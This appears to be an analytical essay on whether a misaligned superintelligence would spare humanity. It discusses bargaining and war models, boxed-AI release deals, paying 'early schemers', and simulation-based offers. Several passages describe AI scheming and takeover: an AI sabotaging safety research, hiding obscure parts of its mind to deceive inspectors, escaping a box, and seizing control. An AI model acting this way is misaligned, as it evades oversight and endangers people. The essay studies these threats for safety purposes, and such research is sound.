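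Suppose that humans have only one chance in a million of winning (*q* = 10⁻⁶), and that the AI would lose a billionth of the reachable universe in the fight (*k* = 10⁻⁹). The AI would then concede up to 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ of the reachable universe. This is about 100,000 times the middle estimate of what it would give up by leaving humans alive (10⁻¹¹), and 1,000 times the cautious estimate (10⁻⁹). It is also about as much as the AI would lose from a delay of 5,000 years. Humans who were almost certain to lose could thus still have enough bargaining power to survive and to keep far more than the Earth. However, this is the most the AI would concede. It would try to settle for much less, and people who expect to die in the war may agree to almost anything.

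Once the AI has won, *q* and *k* both fall sharply. If it controls the weapons, factories and communications, it might put each at 10⁻¹³. The limit is then 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is less than even Greenblatt's guess at the resources needed to keep humans as uploads. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could act in advance to increase the AI's losses from a takeover, using a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI wants if the AI won. This would raise *k* before the takeover, but would have no further effect on an AI that had already disabled the system or absorbed the damage.

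Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is so much stronger that it loses nothing by fighting. His example is people stepping on anthills. When he posted the paper's introduction on the discussion site LessWrong as *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a reader replied that ants who had learned to negotiate with humans would still have most of their survival problem to solve.

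### Why a bargain could fail while humans are still strong

Even if humans have a lot of bargaining power before a takeover, they may not manage to use it. Fearon gave two main reasons why a settlement can fail even when both sides would benefit. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Second, each may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same two reasons to states racing to build superintelligence, and treats commitment as the larger problem.

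Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war. Scores on AI benchmarks can't easily be turned into a chance of military victory. There has never been such a war, AIs may fight mainly over information and control of the internet, and plans an AI learned in training are hard to interpret. Some people may not accept that a machine could be an adversary, and so put their chance of winning at 100%. Suppose the AI is right that humans have one chance in a million, but humans think the odds are even and expect the war to destroy a fifth of everything. Humans will reject any share below 40%, while the AI will offer at most about a millionth.

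Shifting power is harder to deal with because it can cause war even when both sides agree about their odds of winning. Goldstein expects AIs to become stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps much faster once AIs improve themselves. An AI that has become stronger can demand new terms, whatever it promised earlier.

A two-stage example shows how an AI's inability to make binding promises could lead to war. Suppose that 1% of everything valuable is available now and the other 99% comes later. If war broke out today, each side would have an even chance of winning, a fifth of the total would be destroyed, and the winner would also control the later stage. Humans who fight now can therefore expect 40% of everything. If they keep the peace, the AI can let them have the whole of the first 1%, but by the second stage it is so strong that it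 need concede only about a millionth of what comes later. Peace then gives humans a little over 1%. Both sides would prefer a binding promise to share everything equally over war, but if the AI can't make one, humans do better to attack while they can. The AI can work this out too, and may strike first.

Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from overtaking it. Goldstein notes Fearon's later finding that rational states may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous. He also points out that humans and AIs would probably be bargaining over power itself. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger in the next negotiation, and accepting an off-switch would make it weaker.

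Even if the two sides fight, they might limit the war, which would greatly affect whether anybody survives. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes managed this by relying on obvious boundaries that apply to both, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI may have no territory or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. It would lose little if humans stopped observing such limits, so it would have less reason to observe them itself.

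### Enforceable deals instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose to get around the commitment problem by changing the law before any AI can win. The law now treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. If the AI has somewhat different goals from its owner, the company gains by switching it off or reprogramming it, and the AI gains by preventing this. They model the conflict with these payoffs:

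| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

One argument is that a right not to be switched off would not reliably solve the problem, because it only moves value from humans to the AI. The AI would therefore expect humans to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. There may also be too little value to satisfy both sides. The AI must get more than 1,000 units of value or it will rebel, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will have no reason to make the AI work for them. A transfer can meet both conditions if a one-sided attack by humans yields 5,000, but not if it yields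 3,999, even though the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma in that case.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to go to war would be unenforceable, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each such deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

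The comparison leaves out discounting, which, according to the paper, would in general only mean that more deals were needed. This is true only when the discounting is very slight. If each deal is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*), which is greater than 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. A side that discounts by more than 0.06% per deal will do better to attack, however long trade could last. Impatience alone may not matter much, since the two sides could make thousands of deals a day. But a 0.06% chance that trade will break down at each deal has the same effect as discounting by 0.06% per deal.

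Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side will attack out of fear of the other. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side needs to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade before trading is its better choice. If trade is worth 10,000 to each, about 17% is enough. Contract rights could therefore make peace much more likely if the gains from trade were large, but might do very little if the gains were small.

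A more serious problem is that the model keeps the payoff from attacking fixed at 5,000. As an AI gets stronger, it can win more easily and with more certainty, and it learns to make what it used to buy. It could honour every contract for ten years and attack in the eleventh, when future trade was worth less than what it could take. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of moderate power, and accept that a much stronger one might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. They reply that comparative advantage could keep even a very capable AI in the moderate range for a long time, so their proposal works only while chips are scarce or some similar bottleneck remains.

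They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that trade would restrain an AI that expected to keep needing people, but they provide little evidence about an AI that expected to replace them.

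### While the AI still needs people

An AI that took over tomorrow would need many people to keep it running. According to a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, the AI would soon stop running if everyone suddenly died. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the necessary skill isn't written down, and engineers learned it by working beside other engineers.

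The post answers several objections. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it couldn't be sure of this without practising, and humans would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or force the right people to work for it until it had learned their skills, but there are many of them, spread over several continents. It might not care whether it survived, but then it would have no long-term plans, and so less reason to seize power.

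A reader replied that the author had not seriously tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier. The reader agreed that the AI would need a habitable Earth for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The AI's dependence on humans for electricity and for new chips would probably end at different times. A power grid needs operators and repairs almost at once, whereas an AI with a large stock of working chips would have several years to learn to make more.

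An early AI's dependence on human workers is a strong reason to expect that it would not kill everyone suddenly, but only a weak reason to expect that people would survive for good. It would need engineers, miners and electricians, and the people who feed them, but not everybody. It may also wait to take over until it has robots that can do the work. While it waited, humans would have a real chance of winning a conflict, so their bargaining power would be greatest then.

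### The danger of a second AI

Soares expects an AI that no longer needs people to kill them, partly because they might build a rival. If it let them live, it would have to protect all of its infrastructure from whatever they built next, or run a surveillance system that they would try to outwit.

One commenter proposed in reply that superintelligent police officers could police the humans. These officers would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else, and could also staff the humans' habitat and run its machinery. Ten officers per person, each using a kilowatt, would need about as much power as the sunlight that grows that person's food. For eight billion people that comes to 80 trillion watts, or about 0.04% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

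The danger that would remain matters more. Let *r* be the fraction of the reachable universe that the AI expects to lose because surviving humans might build a rival. Its motive for sparing them must then outweigh *c* + *r*, and *r* could easily be larger than *c*. A one-in-ten-billion chance of losing everything to a rival is an expected loss ten times as large as that from a month's delay. If the AI had only a very small motive to spare humans, the police would have to be almost perfect for sparing them to be worthwhile.

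An AI that had taken over might not find it difficult to keep people alive without letting them build a rival. People can't build a superintelligence without advanced chips, so the AI could take away the chip factories and spare the people. It could also keep people as stored brain scans, which can't build anything. Once the AI had spread to other stars, a rival starting from Earth would be too late to take more than a small part of what it owned. The danger to the AI would be greatest at the start, when it had few machines to watch people with, but at that stage it would also need people to run its power stations.

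## Bargains struck before the takeover

Humans have the most to offer a misaligned AI before it takes over, while they can still refuse to release it. In 2022 Soares imagined people who keep a paperclip maximiser on a computer from which it can't affect the outside world without their permission. It will make no paperclips while confined there, but if released it could turn the whole reachable universe into them. The people offer to let it out in exchange for half of that universe.

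Soares expects such an AI to manipulate its keepers or hack its way out long before anyone could agree on terms. He also expects that some bureaucracy would make the real decision, and would release the AI because a competitor was close behind. But he argues that the bargain would probably fail even if nobody could manipulate the keepers and the decision really was theirs.

### The release must depend on the payment

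In this bargain, the humans release the AI first, and the AI is supposed to hand over half the universe much later, when nobody can make it do so. A CDT agent would keep everything, because handing over half can't cause a release that has already happened. An LDT agent might honor the bargain because, if it were going to cheat, the humans might never have released it. It takes only one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. But this reasoning works only if the humans' decision depended on whether this particular AI would honor the bargain, a requirement called the sensitivity condition.

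Let *x* be the chance that humans release the AI if it would keep the bargain, *y* the chance that they release it if it would break the bargain, and *s* the share they ask for. An AI with linear returns expects *x* × (1 − *s*) if it would keep the bargain and *y* if it would break it, so it keeps the bargain only if *x* × (1 − *s*) is greater than *y*. If humans ask for half, they must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep the bargain as one that would break it.

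Suppose the keepers only partly understand an AI. It seems to follow something like LDT, so they estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its side of the bargain and give them half the universe. That is worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, which sounds better than they can hope for from the next AI, so they release it. Soares thinks this decision kills them. They would have released a dishonest AI for the same reason, because it would have looked the same to them. This makes *x* equal to *y*, so keeping the bargain would only halve the number of paperclips the AI ends up with. Any AI clever enough to see this will cheat, so the 50% estimate was wrong.

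### What the humans would have to check

An AI that would keep the bargain has good reason to make its mind legible so that humans can see this, but one that would cheat has even more reason to appear legible, because it stands to get twice as many paperclips. In Soares's example of how it might do this, the AI leaves a few parts of its mind obscure, and humans, who understand most of the rest, take those parts on trust. An alien superintelligence can read them and finds that the AI cooperates only with agents able to work out that its password is "potato". The AI can then cheat the humans and still trade with the alien.

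Some aliens might refuse to trade with an AI that hid things in this way. Soares doubts that trade with all of them would be worth as much to the AI as half the universe. This reply is much weaker if humans ask for very little, and Soares must then rely on his other guess, that few aliens would object.

The keepers must also be able to tell how much the AI would give, and base their decision on that amount. If they can confirm only that it would give something, it will give the least that passes their test.

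Competition between AIs could hurt humans or help them. Soares warns that if another company is close behind with a similar AI, that second AI could underbid the humans, and the boxed AI might bargain with it instead. But if humans could verify what each AI would do, the AIs would have to outbid each other to be released, and the humans' share would rise.

Humans would then have to say what they wanted done with their half. Soares imagines them asking for diamonds and explaining that a diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI would still need many more details to tell which of its possible plans would satisfy them, and a good future is much harder to define than a diamond. Labelled examples may not help, because people will have labelled some bad outcomes as good when those outcomes looked good, and the AI may conclude that people wanted things that look good. An AI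 trained on human writing would probably understand the request well enough. Humans would find it harder to check that the commitment in the AI's mind refers to what they meant, and that no other part of its mind will later overwrite it.

### Asking only for the Earth

Soares concludes that anyone able to verify such a bargain wouldn't need it. Verifying that an AI will do good things because of a bargain requires all the understanding needed to verify that it will do them unconditionally, plus an understanding of how the bargain works. People with that skill could keep the AI locked up until it wrote the code for a second AI, one they could see would spend 99.9% of the universe on what humans value and 0.1% on paperclips. If the first AI refused, they could store it and try another.

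This argument is convincing if humans ask for half the universe, because they would have to tell the AI what a good future is. If they only ask it to leave the Earth alone, they can describe what they want in physical terms, such as the planet's mass, air, temperature and sunlight. They would also have to account for the AI blocking the planet's light or heating it with waste heat. The AI would probably insist on being free to stop people building a rival, so humans would need to define what counts as preventing one. Even so, specifying all this is much easier than defining a good future.

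Being able to verify this smaller promise also wouldn't mean being able to align an AI. People who could confirm that an AI would spare the Earth could look for one that would do so without a bargain, but that AI might still take everything else. Soares's conclusion is therefore weaker for small requests, though it still implies that someone who could verify only a small promise should keep the box shut if they have the choice.

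A small request also makes the sensitivity condition look much easier to meet. If sparing the Earth means the AI gives up 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, humans need to be only about one part in 100 billion more likely to release an honest AI than a dishonest one, and their judgement seems very unlikely to be worse than that.

Soares replies that the AI has reason to honor the bargain only if the inspection these humans carried out could have caught this particular AI. After its release the AI can study the records, and perhaps scan the inspectors' brains, to find out. If they looked in the wrong place, their decision didn't depend on its honesty, so it has no reason to honor the bargain. It could even decide in advance to honor the bargain only if the inspection was a real test. Humans would then release it in the same cases as if it always honored the bargain, but it would give up nothing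 when the test was worthless. An inspection that worked one time in a million would get humans their share only about one time in a million, however little they asked for.

The AI can cheat safely only if it is very sure that the test was worthless. Soares puts a star system at 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. If the AI's chance of being wrong about the test were greater than that, it would do better to hand over the star system. Being that certain takes about as much evidence as seeing 80 coin tosses in a row land as predicted, and he thinks a superintelligence willing to use a star's worth of resources on the question could probably manage it. Sparing the Earth would lose the AI a larger share, 10⁻¹¹, so 37 tosses would be enough. His answer depends on the AI being able to reconstruct the inspection almost perfectly, which seems plausible if the inspectors and their records survive, and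 less plausible if they don't.

### Why a promise would not bind the AI

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI company that knows a reckless rival is two months away from a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the company's own AI. The company and its AI would both gain from an honest deal in which the AI grows into a superintelligence and shares the universe with humanity. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break the deal, because it would have no sense of honour and no punishment to fear.

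Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A reputation for keeping promises is useful, but the benefit comes much later, and evolution could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation depended on it. It produced a general dislike of cheating instead. AI training is a different process and would probably produce different shortcuts. If it did give an AI a preference about promises, they expect that preference to be about as loosely related to keeping deals as a taste for ice cream is to having children.

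Even humans often break agreements when one side becomes much stronger. Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. The British East India Company helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal, and before long it was effectively ruling Bengal itself. However, according to the supplement, many other rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to stay honest, but an AI that has taken over won't need humans' cooperation again.

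The AI might be able to bind itself to a bargain, but humans couldn't tell whether it had. The supplement compares humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so buying makes sense if the car is more than 80% likely to work. But salesmen who notice that a buyer can't judge cars will bring out the broken ones, so the buyer can't use the share of working cars on the lot to estimate whether the one he is offered works. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but humans couldn't check those either.

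In 2014, MIRI researchers showed that agents able to read each other can make binding agreements. They wrote programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after examining the opponent's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot would also cooperate with Soares's rock. Another program, PrudentBot, exploits some opponents of that kind but still cooperates with others that provably cooperate with it. Two superintelligences might reach agreements this way, but humans can't read an AI well enough to take part.

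Humans would also have to foresee what the AI would become. A weak AI might promise sincerely and still be unable to bind the superintelligence it grows into. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at age four.

### Rewriting its goals to earn trust

An AI that can't make a credible promise might change what it wants instead. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that has reached human-level intelligence and expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and no longer wants to kill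 everyone when it later becomes able to. The change is a good decision by its old standard, because it will make more paperclips than if the programmers had switched it off.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would normally have to hold before an AI changed its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goals.

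Rewriting its goals would solve one problem with the boxed AI's bargain, since even a CDT agent would hand over the promised share after its release if it now wanted to. The sensitivity condition still applies, but now when the AI decides whether to change its goals or only pretend to. If pretending would get it released 60% of the time, giving up half the universe isn't worthwhile, even if a real change would guarantee its release. If pretending works only 30% of the time, a real change is better as long as it works more than 60% of the time. If humans ask for just a billionth of the universe, a real change is worthwhile once it improves the AI's chances by about one part in a billion.

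An AI that gives human welfare and paperclips equal weight might still not give humans an equal share of resources. If it has linear returns on both, it will spend everything on whichever produces more value per unit of resources, so humans could get nothing. Humans would have to check that the AI's new goals had diminishing returns or specified how to divide resources.

The AI might also cheat by changing its goals and hiding a virus that would later change them back. In the story, the reformed AI would now hate to become a paperclip maximiser again, so it searches its own code for such a virus. It even briefly considers destroying itself to rule out the danger. Its trading partners would also worry about a hidden virus, which makes changing its goals less useful.

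Miller and colleagues don't expect an AI to change its goals in this way if it is by far the most powerful agent around, or can quickly become so. But they suggest it might treat life on Earth well as a signal to other powerful agents it could meet later in space. They add, in the abstract of the journal version, that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Their mechanism would protect humans only if an AI needed human trust for some time and humans could read its goals fairly well. At present they can't, because nobody can inspect a modern AI and find its goals written in a form a programmer could check.

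### Paying weaker AIs for their help

Humans might do better to trade for help from an AI that is too weak to take over. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose this in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is a misaligned AI that conspires against its developers while appearing to cooperate. They call a schemer early if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor.

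In their story, set in 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q quietly sabotages some safety research. It also finds weaknesses in its data centre's security, but never sees a good enough opportunity to attempt a takeover. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable AI, CoCo-R, which leads to a takeover. CoCo-Q could have helped prevent the takeover by showing the company how misaligned it was, but nobody had offered it anything in return.

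Under the proposal, the company pays an AI like CoCo-Q to demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report security holes and reveal any signals its copies use to coordinate. The payment is a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money stays invested until civilisation is stable and investigators with much better tools can study the stored records to see whether the AI kept the deal. An earlier proposal, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, also suggested paying afterwards, when it will be extremely easy to check whether an AI cooperated.

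Stastny and colleagues think the AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. It could instead help a stronger successor win, but that successor may not share its goals or see any reason to reward it. It could try to secretly train the successor to share its goals, but its own developers failed to align it despite having far more freedom to work and better feedback.

Even an AI with linear returns could therefore gain from a deal. Suppose that without a deal, the early AI has a 1% chance of getting the whole universe, a later AI has 49% and humans have 50%. With the early AI's help, the chances become 80% for humans and 20% for the later AI. If humans promise the early AI a tenth of whatever they get, its expected share is 8% of the universe. Even if it thinks humans are only 25% likely to keep the promise, its expected share is 2%, twice what it would be without a deal. After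 giving up the promised tenth, humans have an expected share of 72% instead of 50%.

In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025), Lukas Finnveden shows how much worse the terms become if the AIs all share the same goals and already have a fair chance of winning. If humans sincerely offered half of all future resources, he guesses that they might be 50% likely to follow through, and that the AI might halve the offer's value again because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of the universe to the AI, which might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about making such an offer, since humans would give up a great deal to prevent a fairly unlikely takeover.

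An AI that wants only a small amount is easier to satisfy. One commenter on the Redwood post called the case for deals with such AIs extremely strong, because giving them what they want would use so little of humanity's future resources. Finnveden thinks promises might add less here than expected, because an AI that wants no more than a millionth of the universe may get that anyway from grateful humans. It would be enough for one person in a thousand to give away a thousandth of their resources.

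### Why humans are easier to bind

In these deals the AI helps first and humans pay later, so the AI runs the risk of being cheated. Humans can do more to reassure it than a superintelligence could do to reassure them. They can give the money to independent trustees with legal duties, and build a record of paying AIs what they were promised. If the deal works, other people will still be able to object or go to court when someone breaks a promise, whereas nobody could hold an AI to its promises after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares also want humans to keep their word to AIs, and disapprove of people who promised ChatGPT a $2,000 tip to get better answers and never intended to pay.

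The AI would still have good reasons to doubt that humans would keep their promises. The broken treaties with Native Americans suggest that humans may break agreements with a weaker side, and here the AI is the weaker side. Its developers control almost everything it sees, and can erase its memory of a negotiation while keeping what they learned. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* points out that the institutions needed for such deals don't yet exist.

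*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up to the Redwood and Finnveden proposals, gives a reason for more optimism about trust. An AI that does research inside an AI company would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to plant false beliefs in an AI. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would take more effort than honouring the deal. The weakness in this argument is that developers can already plant beliefs reasonably well by training an AI on tens of thousands of invented documents. The post therefore favours deals in which humans pay quickly and in a form they can't take back.

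It also sorts what humans might buy by how soon they could check whether they got it. They can often verify evidence of misalignment at once, but it takes longer to find out whether an AI did its best on safety research. A promise not to take over is among the hardest things to check, because the AI could give up one plan and keep another in reserve. Early deals are most reliable when humans ask for evidence, and humans then don't have to predict what a superintelligence will do once nobody can stop it, as they do in the boxed AI's bargain.

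The *taxonomy* warns that if AI improves very fast, there may be almost no time to bargain between when companies can control AIs without paying them and when AIs are too powerful to want the payment. A company also has no authority to promise distant galaxies. It could offer perhaps $100 billion, which might mean little to an AI with a real chance of taking everything.

Finnveden roughly estimates how much good a very ambitious deal could do, in which a leading AI company promises 10% of its shares for payments to AIs. He starts with a 15% chance that the offer changes an AI's mind and multiplies it by 50%, because other AIs might have cooperated anyway. He thinks the risk of takeover falls by 17 percentage points if some AIs cooperate, so he multiplies by that too. He then multiplies by 20%, the chance that AIs are hiding goals of their own, and by 55%, because humans might find this out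 without a deal. The result is a reduction in takeover risk of about 0.14 percentage points. He says he wouldn't take the numbers at face value.

This benefit comes entirely from making a takeover less likely. If a later AI took over anyway, it would have promised humans nothing and could seize the foundation's money.

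## Offers made through simulations

Humans in a world where AI development went well would have resources out of reach of an AI that takes over in a different world. They could simulate AIs that have taken over and reward the ones that leave people alive. They would be hoping that a real AI would spare people too, because it couldn't rule out being in a simulation.

### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

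Nelson's 2007 message to the SL4 list describes two possible events in 2040. Either a friendly AI arrives and all is well, or somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to do this, which would kill everyone. Nelson assumes that nobody can change which event happens, and asks what someone in 2007 could still do.

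Nelson therefore makes a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, he will later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and to run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, he will let it finish. The real rogue AI will have read the internet, so it will know about the promise, and it can't be sure that it isn't the copy. Nelson added a second promise because a superintelligence could design a better offer than he could. He will ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best if he had made it in 2007, and act as though he had made that one.

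In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why an AI might take this possibility seriously. An AI that has just become superintelligent uses a small fraction of one planet's resources, so it would be far easier to simulate than one that has spread across galaxies. A mature civilisation could run huge numbers of these simulations with a tiny part of its computing power. Bostrom thought the effect on an AI would depend on its goals. If it wanted something modest, such as forty-five virtual paperclips, it could get everything it wanted inside a simulation, and might behave well to please the simulators even if it could take over the world. A paperclip maximiser would largely ignore the simulators and act as if its world was real, because it could affect the number of paperclips far more if that was true.

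Nelson's rogue AI has a modest goal, but a paperclip maximiser needs a different offer. Matolcsi proposes giving it real planets, outside the simulation.

### Matolcsi's version

The plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* begins with a human civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. The civilisation uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. These simulations only have to fool a young AI, one just clever enough to take over its world that hasn't had time to build much cleverer successors. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the humans could use physical planets, where life would evolve and build AI under a false sky while tiny robots monitored it.

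When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does next. It may stabilise the world and stop anybody from building another dangerous AI, but it mustn't otherwise harm people. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as far as necessary to stop them wiping themselves out. It must do this before making itself much more intelligent or putting any effort into testing whether its world is real. Such tests include starting to colonise space on a large scale and running huge computations to strain the simulators' computers.

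If the AI does all this, the simulators ask their own superintelligences to check that the change will last. They then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, which it may use more or less as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people or starts testing too early, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would add another ten planets if it also improved life on Earth in ways he would approve of and the inhabitants didn't really object to.

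A real AI that follows the same rules can still conquer the rest of the universe after binding itself. As it expands, it will become more and more confident that nobody is simulating anything so large, but by then it will already have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

The humans who bargained with a boxed AI had trouble specifying what they wanted. Matolcsi thinks this matters much less here, because the AI only has to predict what the simulators will reward. He sees this as a harder version of what the AI learned to do in training, which was to predict which answers people would approve of. He published the essay mainly to give a future AI evidence that people like him would want to run these simulations.

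### When sparing humans is worthwhile

Suppose that humans keep control in a proportion *p* of worlds like this one, and that each successful world runs *N* simulations. An AI that spares humans in a simulation receives *R* real planets. One that spares them in reality gives up *C* planets. If the AI has linear returns, it should spare humans when

*pNR* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

For example, take *p* = 0.01, *N* = 1,000, *R* = 10 and *C* = 1, and imagine 100 worlds. Humans keep control in one of them and run 1,000 simulations. In the other 99, a real AI takes over. Of the 1,099 AIs facing the same choice with the same evidence, 1,000 (91%) are in simulations. If they all spare humans, the simulated AIs gain 10,000 planets in total and the real ones give up 99. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't know whether it is in a simulation should therefore spare humans, even if the successful world ran only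 ten simulations.

The offer no longer works if sparing humans delays the AI's expansion by a month, which would lose it about 17 billion stars by Ord's lowest count. Even if the AI values each star only as much as one planet, *C* is now 17 billion, and the 99 real AIs would give up the equivalent of about 1.7 trillion planets so that the simulated ones could gain 10,000. To make the offer work, the successful civilisation would have to offer about 1.7 billion planets per simulation instead of ten. The total would still be less than two billionths of what that civilisation could reach.

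Matolcsi expects the simulators to find out how much the AI thinks it will lose through delay and to offer significantly more than that. Allowing for aliens expanding towards Earth, he estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million of its reachable resources by waiting a year, and he thinks people would readily give up one part in ten million. But with those figures, the offer works only if *p* is above about 9%, because the successful worlds have to compensate the AIs in all the unsuccessful ones.

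The AI also can't be sure that the successful humans will honor their offer. One commenter suggested that the AI would put the chance at about 50%, which would halve the expected reward. That wouldn't change the AI's decision in the one-planet example, but it could if the humans had offered barely enough.

### Why the offer works on a CDT agent

Sparing humans in a simulation causes the reward, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will count the reward when deciding whether to spare them. If it thinks it is 91% likely to be in a simulation, it expects to gain 9.1 planets from sparing them (a 91% chance of gaining 10) and lose 0.09 (a 9% chance of losing 1). It doesn't need to believe that its choice influences a copy of itself elsewhere, or that distant humans have predicted what it will do.

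A CDT agent might want to find out whether its world is real before it decides. But an AI that tests this in a simulation forfeits the ten planets. Testing therefore risks that reward to save one planet if the world is real, at the same odds as before. If the AI became certain that its world was real before it had bound itself, CDT would give it no further reason to spare anyone. An LDT agent could still have a reason, but only if whether the humans rewarded it depended on what it would do after learning this.

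Some commenters on the essay thought the huge number of simulations distracted from the trade between worlds. One argued that an AI with a good decision theory would consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humans would offer. Matolcsi agreed that ideal agents would reason this way, but thought his critics were far too confident that the first AI to take over would be one. It might follow something like CDT, which he considers very common among humans. A commenter disputed that it is common, arguing that people don't naturally respond to threats as CDT recommends. If either kind of AI might take over, actually running the simulations makes the offer more robust, because it can influence an AI that would never trade on the basis of a prediction.

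### Counting copies or weighing stakes

The 91% figure depends on self-locating probability, the probability an agent assigns to being in one place rather than another when its evidence would be the same in both. In Elga's 2004 paper on this problem, a villain called Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have created an exact duplicate of him in identical surroundings, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil should consider himself equally likely to be either one. With 1,000 duplicates, the same principle would make him about 99.9% sure that he was a duplicate. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson wrote that he suspected Elga wouldn't actually let himself be deterred.

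How to count copies is less clear if the universe is infinite, since there may be infinitely many real and simulated AIs. Some people instead give each situation a "measure", a weight that can differ between copies. In 2022, Soares thought that simulated copies probably had a small weight compared with those in ordinary physics. If a simulated copy counts for a fraction *m* of a real one, sparing humans is worthwhile when *m* × *pNR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. In the one-planet example, this holds if *m* is above about 1%. Successful humans could make up for a smaller *m* by running more simulations or offering a larger reward in each. They could also use the physical planets with false skies, which Matolcsi sees no reason to weigh less than the Earth.

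Bostrom's paperclip maximiser ignores the simulators because much more is at stake if its world is real. This would be a good reason to refuse if the simulators asked for the whole universe. But if they ask it only to spare the Earth, the AI keeps almost everything else whatever it decides, so it stands to lose only *C* in reality. It should compare *C* with the reward *R*, weighting each by its probability.

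If the AI weighs stakes in this way, the number of copies no longer matters by itself. One simulation with a reward of 10,000 planets gives a linear maximiser as much reason to spare humans as 1,000 simulations with a reward of ten planets each. But with only one simulation, the AI would think itself 99% likely to be in the real world. An AI that acted only on the more likely possibility would ignore the single large offer but accept the many small ones. Matolcsi prefers many small rewards because the AI may not maximise expected value.

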